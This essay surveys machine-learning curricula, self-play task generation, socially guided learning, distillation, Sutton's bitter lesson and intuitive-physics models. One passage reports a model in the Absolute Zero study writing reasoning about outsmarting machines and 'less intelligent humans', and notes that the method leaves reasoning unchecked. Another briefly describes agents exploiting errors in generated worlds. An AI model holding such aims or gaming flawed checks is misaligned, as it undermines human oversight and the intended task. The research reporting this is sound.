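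Before using a task for training, the program has the agent play it ten times, then has a control player that acts at random do the same. It accepts the task only if the agent rarely scores very high and usually beats the control by some margin, and the control does badly. Nobody has to set the exact thresholds, because they are adjusted during training. Several agents train side by side, and the program occasionally replaces a weaker one with a copy of a stronger one, slightly altering the copy's thresholds.

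Training took five generations, and each after the first began by imitating the best agent of the previous one. According to DeepMind, an agent in the last generation played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds over 200 billion steps. It earned some reward in 95 per cent of the test tasks kept out of training, and the other 5 per cent were impossible even for a person. This is a lenient measure, since a single rewarded moment in a two-minute game is enough. On 42 tasks that people had written, including hide-and-seek and capture the flag, it averaged 585 points out of 900.

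Some of the agent's behaviour in unfamiliar situations is more impressive than these averages suggest. In one test it had to reach an object on an upper floor in a world without ramps, a situation that could not arise in training. It threw things around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place with a gadget, and climbed up. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the throwing may just be a habit the agent falls back on when nothing else works.

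The successor, AdA, may have to discover a task's rules by experiment. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, added rules such as one that replaces a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when they come close together. The agent gets several attempts at a task and remembers the earlier ones, but its weights don't change during the test. The rules allow more than 10^40 possible tasks. The main agent trained for 100 billion steps on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion.

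Bauer and colleagues compared AdA with human players on 30 hand-written tasks. AdA's scores rose with extra attempts at least as steeply as the players' scores, especially over the first few attempts. The comparison is rough because the players complained of lag and some tasks demanded very precise control. People solved a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using one object to move another, which almost never happened in AdA's training.

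### Choosing tasks against adding scale

Researchers on both projects tested how much task selection contributed to their results. When Stooke and colleagues removed it from a 20-billion-step run and changed nothing else, scores on the tasks the agent did worst on fell by about 65 per cent. The effect was even greater early in training. An agent trained with neither task selection nor a special reward for exploring learned nothing useful.

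For AdA, Bauer and colleagues compared random sampling with two ways of choosing tasks. One was a filter like the earlier XLand one. The other, like the method Jiang's group had used, kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, here estimated from how badly the agent had predicted its own results. Both did much better than random sampling, and the archive did best when the agent had many attempts. Both also moved from simple tasks to complex ones, although nobody had specified that order.

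Scores also rose when the part of the network that handles memory grew from 6 million to 265 million weights, when the memory was longer, and when the pool held 25 billion tasks instead of 200 million. The larger pool helped larger networks more. Bauer and colleagues varied these factors one at a time and used a single random starting point for each, so their results don't show whether a larger network could make up for random tasks.

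Bauer and colleagues found that a network with 265 million weights did much worse than one with 23 million when both started from scratch. The larger network pulled ahead only when it spent its first four billion steps partly imitating a small network that had already been trained. Imitation helped even when the teacher and student were the same size and together had no more experience than a network trained alone. They suspect that a network picks up bad internal habits early and that imitation avoids them, which would be another case of primacy bias.

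Choosing tasks helped in XLand, but in the picture experiments no order beat ordinary shuffling when training was long enough. The results differ because a random example can teach more in the picture experiments. A labelled photograph, easy or hard, gives a network an error to reduce, but a random XLand task usually gives an agent either no reward or a reward for standing still. The choice of examples mattered in the parity puzzle for the same reason, since ordinary examples gave the network almost nothing to learn from.

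### Problems that a language model sets itself

A language model trained with reinforcement learning also needs a supply of problems at the right level, and people find it expensive to write them. In *Absolute Zero*, the model earned the most for inventing problems that it could only just solve. The problems were of three kinds, all built from short programs. Take a program that reverses a list and doubles each number, the input 1, 2 and the output 4, 2:

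- In *deduction*, the model gets the program and the input and has to find the output.
- In *abduction*, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that works.
- In *induction*, it gets examples of inputs and outputs with a description, and has to write the program.

The model invents each new problem using a few of its earlier ones as examples. A computer then runs the problem's program to get the right answer, and rejects programs that crash or use forbidden functions. The process began with one program that returned its input unchanged.

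The method raised the average mathematics score of a 7-billion-weight model specialised in code by 15.2 percentage points, although the model had practised only on programs. Comparable models that trained on code problems written by people gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics. The skill carried over to another subject, which is encouraging evidence of its sturdiness. But "zero" refers only to the practice problems, because the model had already been trained on trillions of tokens, including a great deal of mathematics. The practice may therefore have drawn out abilities it already had.

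R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues published later in 2025, applied the idea to mathematics problems in words, where no computer can run the question and supply the answer. One copy of a model, the challenger, writes questions. Another, the solver, answers each one ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the challenger's reward is essentially

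1 − 2 × |p − ½|

which is highest when the solver is split down the middle.

The gains shrank quickly. An 8-billion-weight model's score on mathematics tests rose from about 49 per cent to 53 after one round, but only to just under 55 after three. The answer key also got worse. When the researchers checked it with a stronger model, 79 per cent of the answers were right in the first round and 63 per cent in the third. As the questions get harder, the solver more often repeats the same wrong answer, and the procedure then trains it on that answer. The reward makes this worse by steering the challenger towards the questions on which the solver's vote is least reliable.

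*Absolute Zero* also reported worrying output from Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta. During training with the method, the model's written reasoning for one task included the aim of outsmarting other machines and less intelligent humans. The researchers called this an "uh-oh moment" and said that such systems still need human oversight. This is weak evidence of any lasting goal, since a model trained on plenty of science fiction can produce a sentence like that by chance. But it does expose a gap in the method, which checks only the programs and the answers, so a model can write anything in its reasoning and still receive the full reward.

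Work in 2026 has extended the method to other tasks. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models to answer questions by searching for information. One copy of the model writes questions that take different numbers of search steps to answer, and is rewarded less for simple ones as the other copy improves. The resulting agents reportedly matched or beat agents trained on questions written by people. The search results tie the questions to something outside the model, much as running the code does in *Absolute Zero*.

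That is harder for tasks without a single right answer, such as writing an essay. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the challenger and the solver. A judge trained in the same loop could drift with them, as R-Zero's votes did, so the important test is whether its verdicts still match people's after many rounds.

### Worlds made from video

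Programmers wrote the physics of XLand, and every task in it uses the same few shapes and colours. A *world model* is a network that learns from video to predict what a viewer will see after each action, so it can generate surroundings that nobody has programmed. In August 2025 Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, which produces such a world from a written description. A person or an agent can move around in this world at 24 frames a second, and it stays consistent for a few minutes.

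DeepMind's agent SIMA 2, which had learned mostly from recordings of people playing video games, could follow instructions in Genie 3 worlds it had never seen. It then improved in new games, without further human demonstrations, by practising tasks that another model set and marked. A generated world, a stream of new tasks and a learner that practises them together come fairly close to an open-ended upbringing, but these parts have had more success separately than in combination.

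The clearest test of training inside a generated world is smaller in scale. In 2025 Danijar Hafner and colleagues trained a world model called Dreamer 4 on recordings of people playing Minecraft, then trained an agent entirely inside it. In the real game, the agent obtained a diamond, which takes a long chain of steps, in fewer than one in a hundred attempts. No earlier agent had done this from recordings alone, without practising in the game.

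A generated world has drawbacks that XLand doesn't have. It has no built-in rule for checking whether the agent has reached its goal, so another model has to judge from the images. The agent may also learn to exploit errors in the generated physics, such as a wall that disappears when the agent looks away. Developers already use such worlds where real experience is rare or dangerous. In early 2026 the self-driving car company Waymo presented a simulator built on Genie 3 that can generate events such as a tornado on the road.

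### Is open-endedness necessary?

Some of the researchers behind these projects think that this line of work leads to machines more capable than people. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define an open-ended system by what an observer can make of it. Suppose the observer studies everything the system produces up to time t and then tries to predict what it will produce at a later time T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error. The system is open-ended if its output is

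- *novel*, meaning that for a fixed t the error keeps growing as T moves further into the future, and
- *learnable*, meaning that for a fixed T the error shrinks as the observer studies more.

An untuned television does not meet the definition, because its static will be no harder to predict next year than tomorrow. Neither does a textbook, because a reader who has finished it will find nothing new in it.

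They argue that a superhuman system must be open-ended because it must make discoveries that are new to people and that people can learn from. This is plausible, but it concerns what the system produces, not how it is trained. A system trained on a fixed collection of text might still make endless discoveries. Wang and colleagues make a different argument, that evolution is the only process that has ever produced human-level intelligence and that it works by creating new problems along with their solutions. If they are right, such a process can succeed on the scale of a planet over billions of years, but other methods might succeed too.

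The main objection is that people still choose the space of tasks in all these projects. Wang's group chose five kinds of obstacle, XLand's designers chose its objects and relations, and a developer using PAIRED must supply the settings that the builder may change. A world model is less restricted but still limited by what people have filmed. Each system found tasks and behaviour that its designers hadn't planned, but only within those limits. AdA's trouble with tools suggests that a learner is weak wherever its world offers little practice.

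The objection is weaker when programs are the source of tasks. A general programming language can express any computation, so it sets no limit on how hard the tasks can get. But most of the tasks it can express are worthless. A program that shuffles a list four hundred times in an arbitrary way may be just hard enough to earn a high reward, yet solving it teaches little. The methods described here measure difficulty, novelty or regret, not whether a task is worth learning. In 2023 Jenny Zhang and colleagues, including three of POET's inventors, had a language model choose tasks that people would find interesting, a judgment it had learned from human writing.

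## Does a teacher who responds do better than a fixed body of text?

A program that picks the next task for a learner usually sees only the learner's scores. A parent also notices what the child is looking at and trying to say, and responds. *Socially guided learning* is learning from a teacher who reacts to what the learner does. The best-known evidence that children need it comes from American babies who heard a few hours of Mandarin.

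### Mandarin for nine-month-olds

Young infants can tell apart the sounds of any language, but between six and twelve months they become much worse at distinguishing sounds their own language doesn't use. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, tested whether a short course in Mandarin could reverse this. Nine-month-olds from English-speaking homes had twelve 25-minute laboratory sessions over four weeks. A Mandarin speaker sat about three feet from one to three babies, read to them, played with toys, made eye contact and used their names. A control group had the same sessions in English.

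The researchers then played one Mandarin consonant repeatedly and sometimes switched to a similar one. The babies had learned to turn their heads when the sound changed, because a correct turn set off a mechanical toy. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The Mandarin group scored 65.7 per cent and the English group 56.7 per cent. The Mandarin group's score was not statistically different from that of babies raised in Taiwan.

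Other babies had the same course from high-quality recordings of the same speakers, either with picture and sound or with sound only. They did no better than the English group, although they heard more Mandarin than the babies in the live sessions, about 50,000 syllables compared with about 33,000.

The Mandarin experiment doesn't establish that babies need a teacher who responds, because a person in the room differs from a recording in many other ways. On a five-point scale, the babies' attention averaged 3.5 with a live speaker, 2.8 with video and 1.5 with sound alone. Attention probably isn't the whole explanation, since babies paid more attention to the video than to the sound but learned no more from it. The groups were also small. Only 10 of the 16 babies who began the live Mandarin course finished it and took the test.

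Later studies make responsiveness look less important. UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018) describes an experiment in which Kuhl and two colleagues let 31 nine-month-olds start language videos by touching a screen. Babies who watched with another baby had more mature brain responses to the sounds than babies who watched alone, and the effect was greater when their partners changed often. Since babies can't correct each other's pronunciation, the researchers suggested that company makes infants more alert.

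*Learning from video* (Strouse and Samson, 2021) pooled 59 reports on children up to the age of six. Children learned less from video than face to face, by about half a standard deviation, but the gap shrank with age, and publication bias may exaggerate it. The gap was no smaller for live video than for recorded video, though a live link allows the speaker to react. Being spoken to directly may not matter much either. In *Third Party Social Interaction and Word Learning from Video*, 64 toddlers saw someone name an object, and they were more likely to learn the word when she was talking to another adult than when she was talking to them.

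Infants can sometimes learn from recordings alone. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* cites one experiment in which three weeks of daily videos restored infants' sensitivity to faces of another race, and another in which a CD played at home did the same for foreign musical rhythms.

Babies learn better in company, but it is less clear that they do so because someone responds to them. A neural network doesn't get bored, so any benefit that comes from keeping the learner alert won't carry over to it. The case for giving a machine a responsive teacher needs other arguments.

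### Drifting off the record

One argument concerns recovery from errors. Suppose a network learns to drive by copying recordings of a good driver. The recordings never show the car with two wheels on the grass, because the driver never put it there. If the network steers slightly wrong, the car reaches a position the recordings don't cover, where the network is more likely to make another mistake.

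Let T be the number of steps in the task and ε the chance of an error at each step in familiar situations. If every wrong step costs 1, the worst cases are:

| How the network learned | Worst-case cost | With ε = 1% and T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| By copying a record | ε × T² | 100 |
| From a teacher who corrected its own behaviour | ε × T | 1 |

The upper limit on the copier's errors is 100, which rules out nothing because there are only 100 steps. If the copier has a 1% chance of making its first error at each step and gets every step wrong after that, it is still on course after t steps with probability 0.99^t, and on average it gets about 37 of the 100 steps wrong.

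Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). Their procedure, DAgger, works in rounds, which *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) sets out as follows:

1. The learner acts, sharing control with an expert.
2. The expert labels every situation they reached with the right action.
3. The program adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains the learner on the whole collection.

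In a racing game and in Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods of learning by imitation. But the figure of 1 in the table assumes that the learner keeps its error rate down to 1 per cent in the situations it gets itself into, and that it can recover from its mistakes, which would not be true of driving a car over a cliff.

Language models have a similar problem. A model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the text it continues from, so an early mistake can lead to text unlike anything it trained on.

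### How much a correction can say

The other argument concerns information. Turing complained that a pupil taught only by reward and punishment receives at most one bit per signal. If a teacher replies with a corrected sentence of ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000, the reply can carry up to

10 × log₂ 10,000 ≈ 133 bits.

This upper limit assumes that the pupil couldn't predict any of the words, but most corrections repeat most of what the pupil said. If the teacher changes a single word, the pupil learns which of the ten words was wrong (3.3 bits) and what should replace it (up to 13.3 bits). The total is up to about 17 bits, still far more than a yes or a no provides.

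But a ten-word sentence in a book can carry 133 bits too. The argument is a reason to teach with sentences rather than grades, but it doesn't by itself show that a teacher is better than a fixed text. The teacher's advantage is in correcting mistakes the pupil has just made, while much of a fixed text covers what the pupil already knows or can't yet follow.

### What people do with a reward button

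Both arguments assume that the teacher's signals are clear and accurate, but people's signals are often less so. In standard reinforcement learning, a reward evaluates what the learner has just done. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) tested whether people use rewards this way. Volunteers taught Sophie, a simulated robot in a video-game kitchen, to bake a cake by rewarding or punishing it as it worked.

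*Experiments in socially guided machine learning* reports that volunteers used the reward for guidance as well as feedback, and changed how they taught as they came to understand the learner. They also gave more praise than punishment overall, according to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*.

Each of these habits misleads a program that treats the signals as plain reward. If Sophie has just put down the flour and the teacher gives a reward that means "now use the bowl", the program credits the reward to putting down the flour. Praise can be worse, because it can teach a program that maximises its total reward not to finish the cake. Suppose a teacher praises three moves in five and scolds the other two, so that the robot gains 0.2 points a move on average. Baking the cake in 10 moves earns 2 points and ends the lesson, while wandering about the kitchen for 100 moves earns 20.

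Thomaz and her colleagues therefore changed the learner. They gave people a separate way to direct its attention, and had the learner look at an object before using it, so the teacher could see what it was about to do and step in. These changes helped it learn faster. The separate channel for guidance served much the same purpose as Turing's unemotional channel.

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone instead treat the reward as a person's judgement to be predicted. As UT Austin explains, a program using their framework, TAMER, learns a function H(s, a) that predicts the reward the person will give for action a in situation s, and it always takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up future rewards, because a person who praises a move has presumably already considered where it leads. TAMER also shares each reward among the last few actions,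 to allow for the delay before a person reacts.

People trained TAMER programs to play Tetris well in roughly a tenth of the games that programs learning without a teacher needed. But programs that practised by themselves for thousands of games eventually played far better.

### Babysitting a language model

Nobody can correct a language model by hand for long. At one sentence every ten seconds, eight hours a day, a million corrections would take nearly a year. Ma, Wang and Chai (2024), in *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, therefore used a trained model as the teacher. The student was a copy of GPT-2, a small language model, with random starting weights. Three training steps in every four were ordinary prediction on a fixed text. In the fourth:

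1. The student received the first five tokens of a sentence and finished it, which counted as its trial.
2. The teacher finished the same sentence, as a demonstration.
3. A third model estimated n̂, the training step at which a normally trained model would write each version. The reward for each was log(n̂/n), where n was the student's current step.
4. Reinforcement learning made the student more likely to write the version with the higher reward.

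The reward depends on how long the student has trained. A student that writes a sentence typical of step 5,000 gets a positive reward at step 500, but would get an equally large penalty for the same sentence at step 50,000.

Ma and colleagues called a word half learned when the model's surprisal for it had fallen halfway from its highest to its lowest level. The table gives the average for common words in students that trained on the BabyLM text for the same 10,000 steps. The last column averages over ten thresholds, from half learned to 95 per cent learned.

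| What the student got besides text | Step when half learned | Average step, ten thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 870 | 1,510 |
| Rewards for its own trials | 790 | 1,580 |
| Rewarded demonstrations | 400 | 1,410 |
| Both | 130 | 890 |

With both, the student reached the point of half learning words about seven times as fast as it did from text alone, and it was 1.7 times as fast when averaged over thresholds. By the end of training, the students had about the same vocabulary and did equally well on tests of understanding.

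Trials without demonstrations hardly helped, which fits the information argument, since a grade alone doesn't show the student what it should have written. Adding trials to demonstrations helped a good deal in most comparisons. The exception was a set of words from checklists of children's vocabulary. On those words, a student trained on books passed the ten thresholds at step 930 on average with demonstrations alone, and at step 1,290 with demonstrations and trials.

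Some of the benefit may come just from extra examples. The researchers repeated the experiment with the teacher barred from using 40 words. On the book text, the student took about 1,260 steps to half-learn a set of these words, slightly longer than a student with no teacher. So the teacher sped up learning only for the words it used. None of the four main variants has a student read the teacher's sentences as ordinary text, so they don't separate the value of a reply from the value of seeing more sentences that are clear and typical.

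The design of the reward also matters. In 2021 Mitja Nikolaus and Abdellah Fourtassi found that learning by speaking from the start made a model worse. Their reward measured how many short strings of words the model's sentence shared with a reference sentence, which is a crude way to judge whether the sentence makes sense.

Ma's student also relied on models that had much more training. Its teacher had trained for 100,000 steps, ten times as many as the student. The model that estimated n̂ was a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, which had trained on far more text than either. Counting only the student's training text makes the method look more efficient than it is.

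### BabyLM's teachers

*BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) announced an interaction track in the BabyLM competition for models that learn from a teacher, which could adapt its material to the student. The organisers closed the track in 2026 after poor results.

Even so, the entries suggest where a teacher helps. Jonas Mayer Martins, Lisa Beinborn and colleagues had a student model write stories, which a pretrained model rated for readability, coherence and creativity. They reported that a million words of this practice improved storytelling as much as 410 million words of ordinary reading. This is a large reduction, but only for the one skill tested, which the student had practised directly and the 410 million words were not chosen to teach.

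*Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025) studied teaching through conversation. The title refers to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a learner can do only with help. In early trials, large commercial models made poor teachers, often failing to answer what the student had said. They improved when instructed to act as a caregiver and given a description of the learner. The researchers then fine-tuned a student model on examples of good replies, and its answers became more grammatical and coherent. Adjusting the teacher's language to the student, the most parental part of the method, added little. This counts against the idea that a teacher must meet the pupil at its own level, at least for a model this small.

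### A teacher that marks every word

Teacher models have had more success in the fine-tuning of models that already know a great deal. *Distillation* trains a small student model to match the probabilities of a larger teacher. In the usual form, the student learns from a fixed collection of texts, often written by the teacher. In *on-policy distillation*, which Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues set out in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), the student writes its own answers and the teacher grades each token. The student tries to reduce the average of

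ln p_student(x) − ln p_teacher(x)

over the tokens x that it wrote. The difference is large wherever the student was confident about something that the teacher considers unlikely.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a blog post by an American AI company, illustrates the advantage with a sum that a student answers wrongly with 21. Ordinary reinforcement learning tells the student that 21 is wrong, but not whether it mistook the order of operations or slipped in the arithmetic. Suppose the sum is 5 + 2 × 3, and treat each phrase as one token. With invented probabilities, the teacher's marks might look like this:

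| The student's phrase | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "To solve this," | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| "first add 5 and 2," | 0.60 | 0.01 | 4.09 |
| "which makes 7," | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| "and 7 times 3 is 21." | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.02 |

Nearly all the penalty falls on the second phrase. The student isn't penalized for the last two, since they are correct arithmetic given what came before. This addresses both problems, because the student is graded on every token, and in situations it reached through its own mistakes, as a learner is in DAgger.

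Comparisons with fixed text favour on-policy distillation. Agarwal and colleagues found that it improved students roughly 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as the standard method with a fixed dataset in summarising, translation and arithmetic. In 2025 the Qwen team at Alibaba trained an 8-billion-weight model on a fixed set of answers. It then solved 55.0 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Starting from that model, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 per cent and took 17,920 hours of chip time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 per cent and took 1,800 hours.

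The model scored 19 points higher than with fixed text, but it also had 1,800 hours of extra training, so the comparison isn't quite like for like. The comparison with reinforcement learning is fairer, since both methods started from the same model. McKay reports in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* that Thinking Machines Lab later got a similar result, reaching 70 per cent on the same test with about a tenth of the computing that reinforcement learning needs.

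Research in 2026 has been more cautious. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog summary of one of these papers, agrees that students soon reach situations that are rare or missing in a fixed set of teacher texts, but reports that token-by-token marking is surprisingly brittle on long tasks. One likely reason is that, after a few thousand tokens of a weaker model's muddled reasoning, the teacher too is reading text unlike anything it would write, so its probabilities become a poor guide.

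The teacher's marks can also do harm. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, an Apple study by Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, starts from the observation that researchers don't know when such marking helps, when it hurts, or which teacher to use. It also considers *self-distillation*, in which the teacher is a copy of the student with extra context, such as the correct answer. Such a teacher has the same training as the student, so any gain must come from the extra context and the practice. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) examines whether ordinary students absorb the teacher's knowledge or mostly improve by practising.

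In nearly all these language experiments, the teacher was a model trained on a huge body of text, so the student received a condensed version of what the teacher had learned from it. Human schooling works this way too, and it is a practical way to make small models. But these experiments don't show whether responsive teaching could replace the huge body of text. To find out, researchers would have to count the teacher's training text as part of the student's, or use human teachers.

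## Does the bitter lesson count against childlike design?

Researchers gave their programs teachers, lessons and curiosity largely because children have them. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks that copying people's ideas about how minds work is usually a mistake. His "bitter lesson" is the best-known objection to childlike design. Sutton also wants machines to learn more as animals do, which makes the objection slightly awkward, but his views are consistent once we distinguish the different meanings of "childlike".

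### Ever cheaper computation

Sutton (2019) drew the evidence for *The Bitter Lesson* from four fields. In chess, many researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later, when programs combined search with *self-play*, in which a program learns which positions tend to win by playing against itself. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, statistical methods that needed much more computation beat programs containing knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced programs that researchers had written to look for edges and simple solid shapes.

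Sutton's argument has four steps:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales up search and learning.

He explains the pattern by the falling cost of computation. On a computer that never gets faster, adding knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. Suppose the knowledge is worth as much as a computer ten times faster, and that the computation a given budget can buy doubles every two years. A rival program with no such knowledge catches up in

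2 × log₂ 10 ≈ 6.6 years,

and after twenty years it has about a thousand times as much computation as it started with. The numbers are invented, but the argument needs only steady growth and a benefit that stays fixed.

Sutton's argument also depends on programs with built-in knowledge making poor use of extra computation, since otherwise they would stay ahead. He admits that building in knowledge and relying on computation don't have to conflict, but says they do in practice, because time spent on one is time not spent on the other, and because built-in knowledge makes programs more complicated and harder to scale. This is the weakest step in his argument. He supports it with four histories that he chose himself, and doesn't look for cases where built-in knowledge kept helping.

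Sutton advises building in only methods that can find and capture the world's complexity. He wants agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

### Three meanings of "childlike"

Builders can make a machine childlike by giving it the knowledge they think infants are born with, for instance that the world is made of solid objects that go on existing when nobody sees them. The bitter lesson counts most directly against this kind of childlike design. Sutton names space, objects and other agents among the things programmers should stop trying to build in.

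Builders can also copy a child's schedule. Sutton doesn't discuss schedules, but a hand-made one is also human knowledge, about learning rather than about the world. Wu and colleagues' picture experiments fit his account well, since easy-first lessons helped when training was short but not when it was long. The parity puzzle fits it badly, because a good schedule removes most of the difficulty at once, while cheaper computers would take years to do the same. With 100 bits, each hidden bit added between five and ten multiplies the number of possible sets by 9 to 16. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, making up for each added bit would take six to eight years. Automatic curricula mostly escape the objection, because a program that searches for useful tasks can use more computation to search harder.

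The third meaning is learning from one's own experience, which is close to Turing's "blank sheets" and which Sutton favours. But his 2019 essay doesn't favour experience over bulk training. It cites speech recognition with huge training sets as a success, and language models have improved with computation about as reliably as anything in AI. Sutton needed a further argument for preferring experience, which he supplied six years later.

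### Does a machine need to be told about objects?

The best test of built-in knowledge so far concerns *intuitive physics*, the everyday expectation that things don't vanish, pass through each other or change shape for no reason. In a method called *violation of expectation*, psychologists show a baby a possible event and a matching impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind one screen and comes out from behind another without crossing the gap between them. Babies tend to look longer at the impossible event. Some psychologists conclude that people have *core knowledge*, innate or very early systems for reasoning about objects, space, number and other agents.

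Researchers use a network's prediction error as a measure of surprise, because a network has no gaze to measure. The network gets a pair of videos right if its error is larger on the impossible video than on the possible one, and random guessing would get 50 per cent of pairs right.

Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, built a network called PLATO. One part turns each object in a video frame into its own short list of numbers. A second part keeps a memory for each object, computes how the objects affect one another, and predicts the next frame. The researchers also trained networks that represent the whole scene as a single list. The table compares PLATO with the stronger of these, which had more weights than PLATO. The researchers trained both on the same simulated videos of moving objects,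 which did not include the test events.

| What the test checks | PLATO (%) | Network without objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Things move along unbroken paths | 89 | 71 |
| Moving things change direction only as inertia allows | 73 | 69 |
| Solid things don't pass through each other | 72 | 50 |
| Things don't vanish when hidden | 68 | 51 |
| Things keep their shape and colour | 66 | 49 |

The test was strict because the researchers made each impossible video by splicing together pieces of possible ones, so both kinds contained exactly the same frames in a different order. PLATO also did well on another group's videos, which included rabbits and bowling pins it had never seen, scoring 77, 79 and 97 per cent. It still averaged about 75 per cent when trained on only 28 hours of video.

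Object structure seems to have made the ability more robust, since its advantage was considerably smaller in preliminary work where the training videos were much more like the test ones. Scientific American quoted Susan Hespos, an infant researcher who wrote a commentary on the study, as saying that "learning from experience goes far. But only so far."

However, PLATO didn't learn to pick out objects, because its makers supplied the outline of every object in every frame and a label that followed it through the video. They point out that this information is not enough by itself, since an untrained PLATO failed the tests. But infants have to divide a scene into objects themselves, and this is a large part of their task.

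### Learning physics from cooking videos

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tried the opposite approach at Meta. Their network, V-JEPA, has no built-in objects. During training it sees a video with some regions hidden, and it has to predict what an encoder would produce for those regions, not the pixels themselves. If V is the visible part and H the hidden part, training reduces

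‖predictor(encoder(V)) − encoder*(H)‖₁,

the total gap between two lists of numbers, where encoder* is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. This allows the network to ignore unpredictable detail, such as how leaves flutter, and keep whatever helps it predict.

V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on one set of paired videos, 66 per cent on a second, called GRASP, and 62 per cent on a third, called InfLevel, which Gary Marcus, a prominent defender of innate structure, had helped to write. Large models that learn mainly from text did little better than untrained networks, and so did a network that predicted pixels. V-JEPA was good at noticing that an object had vanished, but on solidity it did no better than an untrained network in either GRASP or InfLevel.

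The 98 per cent is probably a little high, because the researchers chose how much past video the network could use separately for each property, picking whichever amount gave the best score. Their claim that understanding physics doesn't require core knowledge is reasonable for object permanence and a few other concepts, but unproven for the rest.

They also trained a version on only 128 hours of how-to videos, and it still scored over 70 per cent on every property in the first set. But every version processed the equivalent of 30 years of video in total, so this one went through its 128 hours about two thousand times. Here computation partly replaced the object structure used in PLATO, as Sutton predicted.

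A harder test later in the year undid much of the good news. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, the head-camera footage of three children, and compared it with other networks on IntPhys2, a newer set with moving cameras, shadows and more natural hiding places:

| Network | Training video | Score on IntPhys2 (%) |
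|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam, 472 hours | 50 |
| Pixel-predicting network | SAYCam | 53 |
| V-JEPA | How-to videos, 128 hours | 54 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Mixed video, over 1.73 million hours | 52 |
| People | | 96 |

More than ten thousand times as much video made no difference, and neither did footage from a child's viewpoint. These results count against the expectation that intuitive physics will appear just by adding video. They don't show that innate knowledge is what is missing, because Su and colleagues didn't test PLATO, which would first need someone to outline the objects. Another possible explanation is that V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time, so it may lose track of things that stay hidden for longer.

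Both teams suggest that a network may need to act as well as watch. A baby who pushes a cup off a table knows which movement came first. V-JEPA did badly on collisions, and Garrido and colleagues think an agent might learn about them by acting. Su and colleagues would like to train on footage that also records the child's movements. If they are right, the physics results favour the third sense of "childlike" over the first.

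### Where the human design went

Rodney Brooks, who had led the work on Cog, answered Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that "general" methods contain plenty of human knowledge, which people have just put somewhere else. His first example was *convolution*, which applies the same small filter at every position in a picture, so that a network doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. Engineers designed it because they knew that objects can appear anywhere. People also choose a network's layout, training routine and data, and write the labels. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to leave this work out.

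He was right about the hidden work, and V-JEPA is a good example. Its designers built in no knowledge of objects, but they chose to have the network predict summaries rather than pixels, and in their comparisons that choice mattered a great deal. Sutton can accept this, since he allows builders to put in methods of discovery. It is harder to tell whether a given piece of design stops helping as computation grows.

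The advantage of convolution seems to depend, at least in part, on how much data a network is trained on. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested a vision network that uses almost no convolution. It performed worse than convolutional networks after pretraining on 1.3 million images, but better after 300 million. So Brooks's example is a good guide when data is limited, but Sutton's lesson is a better one for a team with a huge dataset.

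Brooks's complaint about the computing power and energy required has held up better. He noted that the computer in a self-driving car uses about 2,500 watts and a human brain about 20, and that chips were no longer improving as fast as Sutton's argument assumed. Training runs have still grown enormously since then, partly because companies have spent far more on them. The bitter lesson therefore still holds for a few rich companies, but a university laboratory or the designer of a small robot has a reason to build knowledge in.

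### What a zebra is born with

The psychologist Brenden Lake and three colleagues made a more direct case for childlike design in 2016, in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They proposed that a machine should begin with something like an infant's "start-up software", a basic grasp of physics and of other people's goals. They left open whether evolution or very early learning provides this grasp. One of their examples was the Atari game Frostbite, which people played far better after two hours than a leading neural network did after more than 900 hours.

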